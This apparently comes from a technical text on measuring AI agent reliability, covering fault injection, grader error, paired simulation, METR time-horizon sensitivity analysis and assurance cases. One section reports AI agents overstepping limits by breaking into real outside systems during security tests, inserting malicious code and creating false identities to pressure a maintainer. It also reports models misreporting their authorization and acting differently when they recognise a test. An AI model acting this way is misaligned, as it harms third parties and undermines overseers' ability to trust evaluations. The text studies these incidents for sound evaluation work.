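A pass rate measured under injected faults doesn't predict the pass rate in real use, because testers usually make faults much more common than they are in real use. Suppose the refund agent makes five tool calls per run, and passes 90% of runs without a fault and 70% of runs with at least one. If 17.5% of calls fail in testing, 62% of runs contain a fault and the pass rate is 78%. If only 2% of calls fail in real use, 10% of runs contain a fault and the pass rate is 88%. To estimate the real pass rate, the tester has to weight the results for the two kinds of run by how often each occurs in real use, as in importance sampling. The tester can get the real fault rate from the tools' logs.

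ReliabilityBench decides separately for each call whether to inject a fault, so an agent that tries a call three times meets three faults in a row only 0.5% of the time. During a real outage, all three calls would fail, so the benchmark may overstate how well simple retrying works. To test outages, the software could keep a tool unavailable for several minutes and record whether the agent waits, asks a person for help or wrongly tells the customer that the refund went through.

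### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose the refund agent's grader correctly passes 98% of good runs but also passes half of the bad ones. If π is the true pass rate, the observed rate is 0.98π + 0.5(1 − π). Solving for π gives:

π = (observed rate − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5)

An observed pass rate of 0.90 therefore implies a true pass rate of 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83, so the failure rate is about 17% instead of 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

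The correction also roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.022 to 0.045, because it divides by 0.48. The tester must also estimate the grader's error rates, usually by having experts review a sample of runs. If the experts found 200 good runs and 50 bad ones, uncertainty about those rates would raise the standard error to about 0.054, and the 95% interval for the true pass rate would run from about 0.73 to 0.94.

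For very reliable agents, the main problem is that the grader marks some good runs as failures. With this grader, an agent that never made a mistake would still appear to fail 2% of the time. To support a claim of a 0.1% failure rate, people would have to review every reported failure and enough of the reported passes to find failures the grader missed.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) measured how well different graders recognize success in customer-service tasks. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory, almost the same as the failure rate across the whole sample (57.3%). Customers can be pleased with a polite agent that has entered the wrong refund in the database, so their satisfaction doesn't measure how reliably the agent completes tasks.

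A language model that could see the tool calls and the task did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations. These figures and the number it accepted imply that it accepted roughly half of the successful conversations and a fifth of the failed ones. Correcting a pass rate for the errors of such a grader would triple the rate's standard error.

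The same grader was much better at ranking agents. Across 25 combinations of model and temperature setting, its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, it ranked the less successful one higher 31% of the time. Some of these disagreements may come from error in the measured success rates rather than from the grader, since each agent had only about 150 conversations and the rates were uncertain by several points.

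Automatic checks of the database can also be wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader had marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it had passed. They couldn't see the database, so some of their judgments were surely mistaken. But the grader compares the outcome with a single expected answer, so it may fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. Estimating the grader's error rates therefore requires reviewers who can see the trace and know the shop's policy.

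The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the reviewed runs as on the rest. A new version of the agent could break this assumption by failing in ways the grader is worse at noticing. Reviewing a fresh sample of runs from each version avoids relying on grader error rates measured on an earlier one.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nothing real seems to be at stake. Suppose an agent fails 10% of real tasks but never fails when it believes it is in a test. If it recognizes 60% of test runs, its measured failure rate will be 4%.

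Model developers and testers treat models' ability to recognize evaluations as a limit on their results. OpenAI does so in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that models may change their behaviour when they recognize an evaluation and so undermine its findings. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Such signs show that the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use, but not how much its failure rate would change or in which direction.

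Several incidents in 2026 showed that a real environment can also be mistaken for a simulated one. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The tests were meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, but instead showed how the models behaved in a real one that had been described as simulated.

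In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and it clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. But when Anthropic showed each tool response on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems.

Anthropic then restarted the run from two earlier points with altered evidence. At one of these points, signs of a real system raised the share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went beyond the permitted systems in about 45% of restarts, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of restarts.

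This model's written beliefs about the setting were a poor guide to its actions, so a tester can't simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and treat the rest as real behaviour. But the 45% isn't the model's failure rate on new tasks, because the restarts began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and earlier actions strongly influenced what it did next. A reminder of which systems were permitted stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

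Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It acted against the target in 69% of restarts from that incident. Adding a record showing that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A small change in what the model was told about permission would therefore have affected the measured rate far more than making the test more realistic.

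An agent's answers to questions about its conduct are also weak evidence of how it will act. When Anthropic paused the Claude Opus 4.7 run and asked the model whether it was authorized to access the company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents for newer models. In one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their rate against real systems could be lower than 30%, or the remark could be an excuse, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5. The results suggest that the newer models are safer in this scenario, but they don't establish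 a failure rate outside it.

Anthropic had not anticipated these failures in its pre-release tests. None of its security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real.

OpenAI made a similar test after its agents attacked an outside company during a security evaluation in July. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The zero result gives an upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's rate only if the number of trials is known, and it would be weak evidence about real use if the model recognized the scenario as a test.

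AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). During one such evaluation in July, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 4.5% to 14%. Because this rate comes from an exercise with some safety filters disabled, it can't be transferred to a customer-service agent.

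Testing whether a model can tell test runs from real ones is a partial check for test awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that models could not reliably distinguish the study's test runs from real deployment data. This makes it less likely that the models behaved differently because they recognized the test. It doesn't show that the test tasks matched real ones in difficulty or frequency, and a later model may notice differences that current ones miss.

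### Pairing simulated and real runs

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same cases in simulation and in real use. At the refund shop, staff could supervise the agent on 200 randomly chosen customer requests, review the outcomes, and then recreate each request with a simulated customer and a copy of the database. This would give a pair of results for each request, one real and one simulated.

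Suppose the agent passes 84% of the real runs and 88% of the simulated ones, and the correlation between paired results is 0.7. The simulated pass rate is then 4 points too high on these requests, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 8. Without the pairing, the interval would extend below zero, because differences in difficulty between requests would add noise.

The tester can also use the simulator to make the real estimate more precise. Suppose the simulated pass rate over 10,000 requests from the same population is 91%. The 200 paired requests, with a simulated rate of 88%, were therefore somewhat harder than average, and the real rate of 84% is probably a little low. The adjusted estimate is:

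real rate on the pairs + b × (simulated rate on all requests − simulated rate on the pairs)

Here b is the slope of a line that predicts real results from simulated ones. It equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, and in this example b is about 0.79. The estimate becomes 0.84 + 0.79 × 0.03, or about 0.864.

If the tester knows the simulated average precisely, this adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.7, the variance falls to 51% of its original value and the standard error falls from 0.026 to 0.019. The 200 real runs then give as precise an estimate as about 390 would without the adjustment. If the tester had simulated only 400 requests, including the 200 pairs, the variance would fall by only half as much.

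This can work even with an inaccurate simulator, as long as its results correlate with real ones. A simulator that always overstated the pass rate by 10 points could still identify the harder requests, and the real runs would correct its average. Without that correlation, even a simulator with the right average wouldn't improve the estimate.

A correlation of 0.7 may be hard to achieve when the agent's behaviour is random. Two runs of the same task by the original refund agent have a correlation of only 0.44, so even a perfect simulator with one run per task would reduce the variance by a fifth. Averaging many simulated runs of each task raises the maximum correlation with a single real run to √0.44, or 0.67, which would reduce the variance by 44%.

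The pairs must also be a random sample of real use. If staff choose only simple requests to supervise, the adjusted estimate will apply only to simple requests. 200 pairs also provide little information about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, even if the simulated and real results agree closely on ordinary requests.

The tester should compare simulated and real results separately for each kind of task, because nearly matching averages hid errors of 20 to 30 points in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. Kantharuban and Mueller compare individual conversations. They give a simulated user a personality derived from one person's conversation, have it attempt the same task, and check whether the agent succeeds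 or fails as it did with that person.

### Official guidance on simulation

Regulators in other fields have already had to decide when a simulation can count as evidence. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) requires manufacturers that rely on virtual testing to establish its credibility. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive. For example, accuracy on dry motorways would not be enough to make a simulator credible for snow.

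The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computer models for medical devices bases the amount of evidence needed on risk, which depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. By that standard, a shop could use a roughly checked simulator to choose between two sets of instructions for its agent that it will later try with customers. It would need much stronger evidence, including real runs, before using the simulator to justify letting the agent send payments without review.

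## How far conclusions move when assumptions change

The evidence a simulation needs also depends on how much its conclusion would change under different assumptions. Sensitivity analysis measures this by changing an input or assumption and recalculating the conclusion.

An analyst can be uncertain about the value of an input or about the form of the model. In the 200 traces of the flight-booking agent, which alternates between planning and tool calls, 33 of 666 tool calls ended the run in failure. The true failure probability could plausibly be from 3.3% to 6.7%, and more traces would narrow that range. But the chain also assumes that a tool call is as likely to fail at step 50 as at step 3. If that assumption is wrong, more traces will make the estimate of the average failure probability more precise, but the average will still be wrong for both steps.

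### Changing the inputs

The simplest method changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The booking agent eventually succeeds in 75% of runs, and varying its tool-failure probability across the plausible range moves that figure between 71% and 79%. An analyst can do this with any model, but it misses the effects of changing several inputs together. For example, if a wrong payment goes out only when an agent and its checker both err, and each errs independently 10% of the time, the risk is 1%. Doubling either error rate raises the risk to 2%, but doubling both raises it to 4%, more than the 3% given by adding the two separate increases.

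A local derivative measures how fast the result changes when an input changes very slightly. For an absorbing Markov chain, it comes from quantities the analyst has already calculated. Let N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q holds the probabilities of moving between planning and tool calls, r the probabilities of going straight to success, and s the starting state. If Q changes by a small amount ΔQ and r by Δr, eventual success changes by approximately:

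ΔR ≈ sN(ΔQ·Nr + Δr)

Here sN is the average number of visits to each state, and Nr is the probability of eventual success from each state. The effect of changing one transition's probability is therefore the average number of visits to the state the transition leaves, times the change in probability, times the probability of eventual success from the state it leads to.

Suppose a better tool cuts the failure probability at each call from 0.05 to 0.03, and the 0.02 of calls that no longer fail return to planning. With the old tool, a run averages 3.33 calls, and a run in planning has a 0.75 chance of success. The predicted gain is therefore 3.33 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.05, which raises eventual success from 0.75 to 0.80. The exact value is 0.18/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03), or 0.804. The prediction is slightly low because it uses the old number of calls, but runs with the better tool last longer and make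 more calls.

An analyst who lowers a failure probability must also decide which other transitions become more likely, since the probabilities of leaving a state have to sum to 1. Cutting the failure probability at planning steps from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 4.2 points if the remaining 0.01 goes to immediate success, but 3.0 points if it goes to another tool call.

The derivative is only reliable near the starting values. If the tool failed 35% of the time, the formula would give the agent a success rate of zero, while the chain gives 37.5%.

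Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, cover the whole range of every input at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws all of them together many times, and calculates how much of the variance in the result each one accounts for. For an input X and a result Y, the index is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To estimate S by simulation, the analyst generates pairs of results with the same X but separate draws of everything else. S is the correlation between the paired results.

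Suppose the booking agent's tool could fail anywhere from 1% to 9% of the time and its planning steps anywhere from 0% to 4%, with all values equally likely. The tool's failure rate then accounts for 59% of the variance in eventual success and the planning failure rate for 41%, with almost none due to their interaction. If the error rates of the agent and its checker could each be anywhere from 0% to 20%, each rate accounts for 43% of the variance. The other 14% arises only when both rates vary together, so changing one input at a time misses it.

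These shares show where better data would help most, but they depend on the range assumed for each input. If further testing narrowed the tool's failure rate to between 4% and 6%, its share would drop from 59% to 8%, even though the agent would rely on the tool as much as before. The usual calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent.

Varying a model's inputs cannot show whether the model has the wrong form, so an analyst fits rival models to the same data and compares their conclusions and their predictions of held-out results. METR's work on time horizons is an unusually well-documented example of this method. The comparison may not expose an error that all the models share, such as unrepresentative tasks.

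### METR's model and its rivals

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its time horizons (the human task lengths at which agents succeed with a given probability) depended on modelling choices. It gave most attention to Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any probability:

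p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, h was 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most likely. Each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate. Until March 2026, METR's code also included a penalty on steep slopes by mistake. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

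The slope affects the 50% horizon because few tasks were long enough to make Opus 4.6 fail. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. If an agent passes 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the likelihood falls so far that the best fit is a flatter curve. The test had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, so the flatter curve made the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long.

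METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

METR tried about ten other models. One gave every agent the same slope. Another multiplied each predicted probability by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Some used the Weibull curve, which Ord had also fitted, or a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the logistic. Others minimized squared error, which reduces the influence of any single surprising failure, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length without assuming a particular curve. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied about 1.5-fold for the 50% horizon and 2-fold for the 80% horizon, and the estimates for most other agents varied less.

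The uncertainty from the sample of tasks is larger than this variation and adds to it. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR compared the models by cross-validation. For each agent and each of the roughly 80 task families, it fitted the curve to the other families and predicted the results on the one left out. Leaving out whole families kept closely related tasks from making the test too easy. The shared-slope model had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, although several others came close.

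The shared-slope model puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published figure of 12 hours. This is a good reason to doubt the published figure. It is not a strong reason to accept 8.4 hours, because most of the tasks were much shorter than either figure, and a model can predict held-out tasks like these well without being accurate for long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found models that predict METR's data better still. The logistic model assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the agent. They replaced this linear relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 agents. METR had previously tried a separate flexible curve for each agent, but this did not improve on the shared-slope model. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes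 and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Simulating noise in the task lengths

All these curves are fitted as if the human times were exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Guesses matter most for long tasks. When METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had times from people who had completed them (METR, 2026).

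Noise in the recorded task times probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best agents, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. It tends to lower 80% horizons, because some tasks recorded as short actually take a long time, and the agent fails them.

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. METR did this with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

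1. Estimate the existing noise. On a logarithmic scale, METR put its standard deviation at 0.78/√n for a task that n people had completed and at 1.05 for a guess.
2. Multiply the task lengths by random errors whose variance is λ times the existing noise variance, and refit the curve. METR did this 200 times at each value of λ.
3. Fit the formula exp(bλ) to the ratio between the new horizons and the original one.
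4. Set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing the existing noise, and multiply the original horizon by exp(−b).

For Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise variance in the data would raise the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.56. Removing the existing noise should therefore divide the horizon by the same factor, from 12 hours to about 7.6. The table gives the results for four of the curves. The unadjusted figures were calculated from METR's adjusted ones and the percentage changes it reports.

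| Curve | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon | 80% horizon, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

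The adjusted 50% horizons agree much better with one another. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears, because all four adjustments use the same estimate of the noise and the same extrapolation formula. The extrapolation is also very uncertain. When METR added the extra noise, the middle 95% of the simulated datasets ranged from no change in the horizon to an increase of 150%.

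Also restricting the analysis to METR's unpublished tasks lowers the adjusted estimates to between 5.1 and 5.6 hours. A series of defensible choices can therefore cut the published estimate of 12 hours by more than half, to near the bottom of METR's interval.

Other defensible choices push the estimates up. METR's human times leave out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. SIMEX cannot detect this problem because it assumes that errors in task length are random, and leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short on average. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

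### METR's later estimates

The test soon became too easy for stronger models. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, it published a new evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

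The leading models' horizon is now about a human working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports this figure for GPT-6 Astra, citing The Information, and says horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is therefore useful for studying the method but far below what current models can do.

Longer tasks are hard enough for the agent to fail, but they also make human completion times harder to obtain, and those times were already the part of the analysis METR was least sure about in March. The results also depend on the type of task. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

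### Extrapolating to high reliability

An agent that works without supervision may need to succeed 99% of the time, and a small difference in slope has a much larger effect at that success rate. The table shows this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success probability | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.8 |
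| 99% | 20 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 6.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | 8 seconds | 18 |

Changing the form of the curve can matter even more. The half-life model would put this agent's 99% horizon at about 10 minutes.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph has no data at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR, explains that a credible one would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly graded. If faulty tasks capped every score at 98%, every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

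METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements. Better results on long tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon by flattening the curve. The similar growth of the two horizons is therefore weaker support than it seems for METR's expectation that horizons at high reliability will grow at a similar rate.

Extrapolating over time magnifies the effect of assumptions in the same way. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's long-run doubling time of 7 months for time horizons with about 3.5 months in more recent data. Growing from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. The doubling time may also shrink as models improve. METR's author notes that in one well-known forecast, a single parameter for this effect can move the arrival of an AI that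 automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Past data do little to settle that parameter's value. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves that matched the existing results about equally well and then diverged.

### Levels, rankings and trends

If every human time in METR's test were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. The doubling time would be unchanged, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number raises the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. This is the main reason METR's trend has changed less under reanalysis than its individual estimates. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%, even where they moved the horizons by a factor of two. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 refitted 18 models with curves whose only constraint was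 that they fall as tasks got longer, and still found a doubling time of about four months.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that even the trend may be an artefact. Only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025. Developers could look up the tasks' topics and train for them, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour tasks, of which there were apparently only six. The logistic fit put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The critique also suggests that the logistic curve practically guarantees exponential growth.

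A METR employee replied by refitting the data with straight lines. The lines fit individual models poorly, but the trend was still exponential. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and to models' average scores on them rising steadily over time. This answers the objection about the curve, since a stall in scores would appear as a stall in horizons under any of these fits. The objection about the tasks remains, because if developers concentrate on the kinds of work in the test, scores on it will rise faster than ability elsewhere, and the trend will be misleading in the same way whichever curve is used.

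An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, a doubling time of 3.3 months. If the longest tasks take half as long as recorded, the final horizon is 6 hours and the doubling time is 4.6 months. METR's author concedes that a consistent error in the guesses for long tasks could have distorted estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

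The levels are the most open to criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. The METR author also accepts that top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR timed, but thinks consistency matters more for measuring the trend than exactly who was timed.

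Results from real work suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter there than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so they finish a given task faster than METR's contractors would.

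OpenAI's figures also suggest that the trend depends on the chosen success rate. A logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| Month | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This is only a rough calculation, because two points are too few to test the shape of a curve and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than two hours. But Naam also finds slow growth at 80% success in OpenAI's monthly data. The doubling time is robust to how analysts process METR's results, but that does not show it is robust to a change of task or of required reliability.

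Agents' rankings tend to be more stable than their estimated horizons, because a task that is harder than its recorded length suggests is often harder for every agent. METR's author says that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, but that differences of 10% or 20% still mean little. A ranking can also depend on the required success rate. At 50% success, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 ranks above one with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8. At 80%, their horizons are 1.2 and 1.8 hours, so the order reverses. The shared-slope model cannot show this reversal because it forces the same order at every success rate.

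A stable ranking can also coexist with almost any level of performance. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that two options with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%, however often a tester repeats the comparison. They also restarted agents from 12 failed tasks and compared three recovery methods: retrying, checking the work or handing over to another agent. With one attempt per method, two separate tests of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best method or methods 85% of the time. Whenever they agreed, all three methods had failed in both tests and therefore tied. The chosen methods succeeded in only 1.4% of further attempts.

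### Finding where a decision reverses

A deployment decision usually depends only on whether the agent's reliability is above or below a limit. The analyst can therefore solve for the value of an assumption at which the decision would change, then check whether the evidence rules that value out.

Suppose a company will deploy the booking agent if it eventually succeeds in at least 80% of runs. With a tool-failure probability of f, the chain gives a success rate of 0.18/(0.20 + 0.80f). Setting this equal to 0.80 gives f = 0.031, so the company should deploy only if the tool fails on fewer than 3.1% of calls. If a new tool fails on 4 of 200 test calls, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, which includes the 3.1% threshold. With 20 failures in 1,000 calls, the observed rate is still 2%, but the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.07%, just below the threshold.

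That calculation holds the other probabilities fixed, so the analyst should repeat it for each of them and for plausible combinations. If the new tool fails 2% of the time, the agent's estimated success rate is 83%. That rate would fall back below 80% if planning steps failed 2.7% of the time instead of 2%. The original traces contain 17 failures in 833 planning steps, which are too few steps to rule out a 2.7% failure rate. The analyst might settle the decision by collecting more planning traces, but not by testing the tool further.

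The same approach works for the form of a model, although there is no single number to solve for. Suppose a company would give Opus 4.6 tasks of a certain length if it succeeded on at least 80% of them. All the curves in the SIMEX table support giving it one-hour tasks, with or without the noise adjustment, but only the shared-slope curve supports giving it 90-minute tasks. When only METR's unpublished tasks are used, the adjusted 80% horizon for the ordinary logistic curve is 61 minutes, so even the one-hour decision has almost no margin before accounting for uncertainty from the sample of tasks.

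Under a stricter requirement, the company's decision may depend entirely on the slope, which it hasn't measured. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of one minute if its slope is 0.70. A company that needs 99% success on one-minute tasks would therefore accept the agent at a slope of 0.8 and reject it at 0.6. Instead of estimating the slope more precisely, it could test the agent on one-minute tasks drawn from its own work. If the agent completed 300 such tasks without a failure, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%, whatever the shape of the curve.

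## From simulated results to an assurance claim

A company that tests an agent on its own kind of task still has to argue from the test results to real use. Suppose the refund agent passes 91% of 10,000 simulated requests, each modelled on a different customer's request. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate in the simulator is 9.5%. The shop can claim that the agent will fail on fewer than 9.5% of real requests only if five premises hold:

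1. The simulated requests come in the same proportions as the requests the agent will receive.
2. The grader counts the right runs as failures.
3. The calculation allows for any dependence between runs.
4. The agent succeeds as often in the simulator as it would on the same requests with real customers and tools.
5. The agent and its surroundings stay the same after the test.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Effect if it is false |
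|---|---|---|
| Task mix | A random sample of real requests, with a check for kinds the test left out | The bound applies to a different set of requests |
| Grading | Expert review of passed and failed runs, with access to the traces and database | The bound includes harmless runs or misses real failures |
| Dependence | One run per request, or an error calculated from whole tasks; start times that would reveal shared outages | The bound is usually too low |
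| Simulator | Real and simulated runs of the same requests | The bound describes only the simulator |
| No change | Version records, retests after changes, and regular review of random requests | The bound describes an agent or a shop that no longer exists |

The 95% covers only chance variation in the test, and a larger simulation would leave all five premises as doubtful as before.

### Assurance cases

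Engineers set out arguments of this kind in an assurance case. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe an assurance case as claims about a system, with the arguments and evidence that support them. No system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so the National Research Council, in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), asks developers to make each claim explicit. In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright add that a case supports its claim only at a particular level of confidence.

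The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s depended on that confidence. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that a review of the whole plant then found one in 1,000 to be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence. The refund shop could similarly cap the agent's payments so that it has less to prove about the agent itself.

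Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built assurance cases for robots that use machine learning. They work out how reliable a robot's classifier must be by starting from a safety target for the whole robot and tracing how component failures could combine to cause an accident. To estimate how reliable the classifier actually is, they divide the possible inputs into small regions. For each region, they estimate how often real use falls there and what share of the inputs the classifier gets wrong, then combine the results. The assurance case must justify every step of that estimate. They applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and recommend re-estimating the key quantities during operation.

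The method assumes that similar inputs have the same correct answer. That is often reasonable for camera images, but two refund requests that differ by one word may need different actions.

### Evidence from agent traces

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applies the idea to 456 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a phone company's service agent, four on each of 114 tasks, with a simulated customer. The benchmark's grader had failed 231 runs. Huang used a program to check the runs against 20 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. The program found violations in 338 runs, including 160 that the grader had passed. These counts exclude violations of a formatting rule that the agent broke almost every time.

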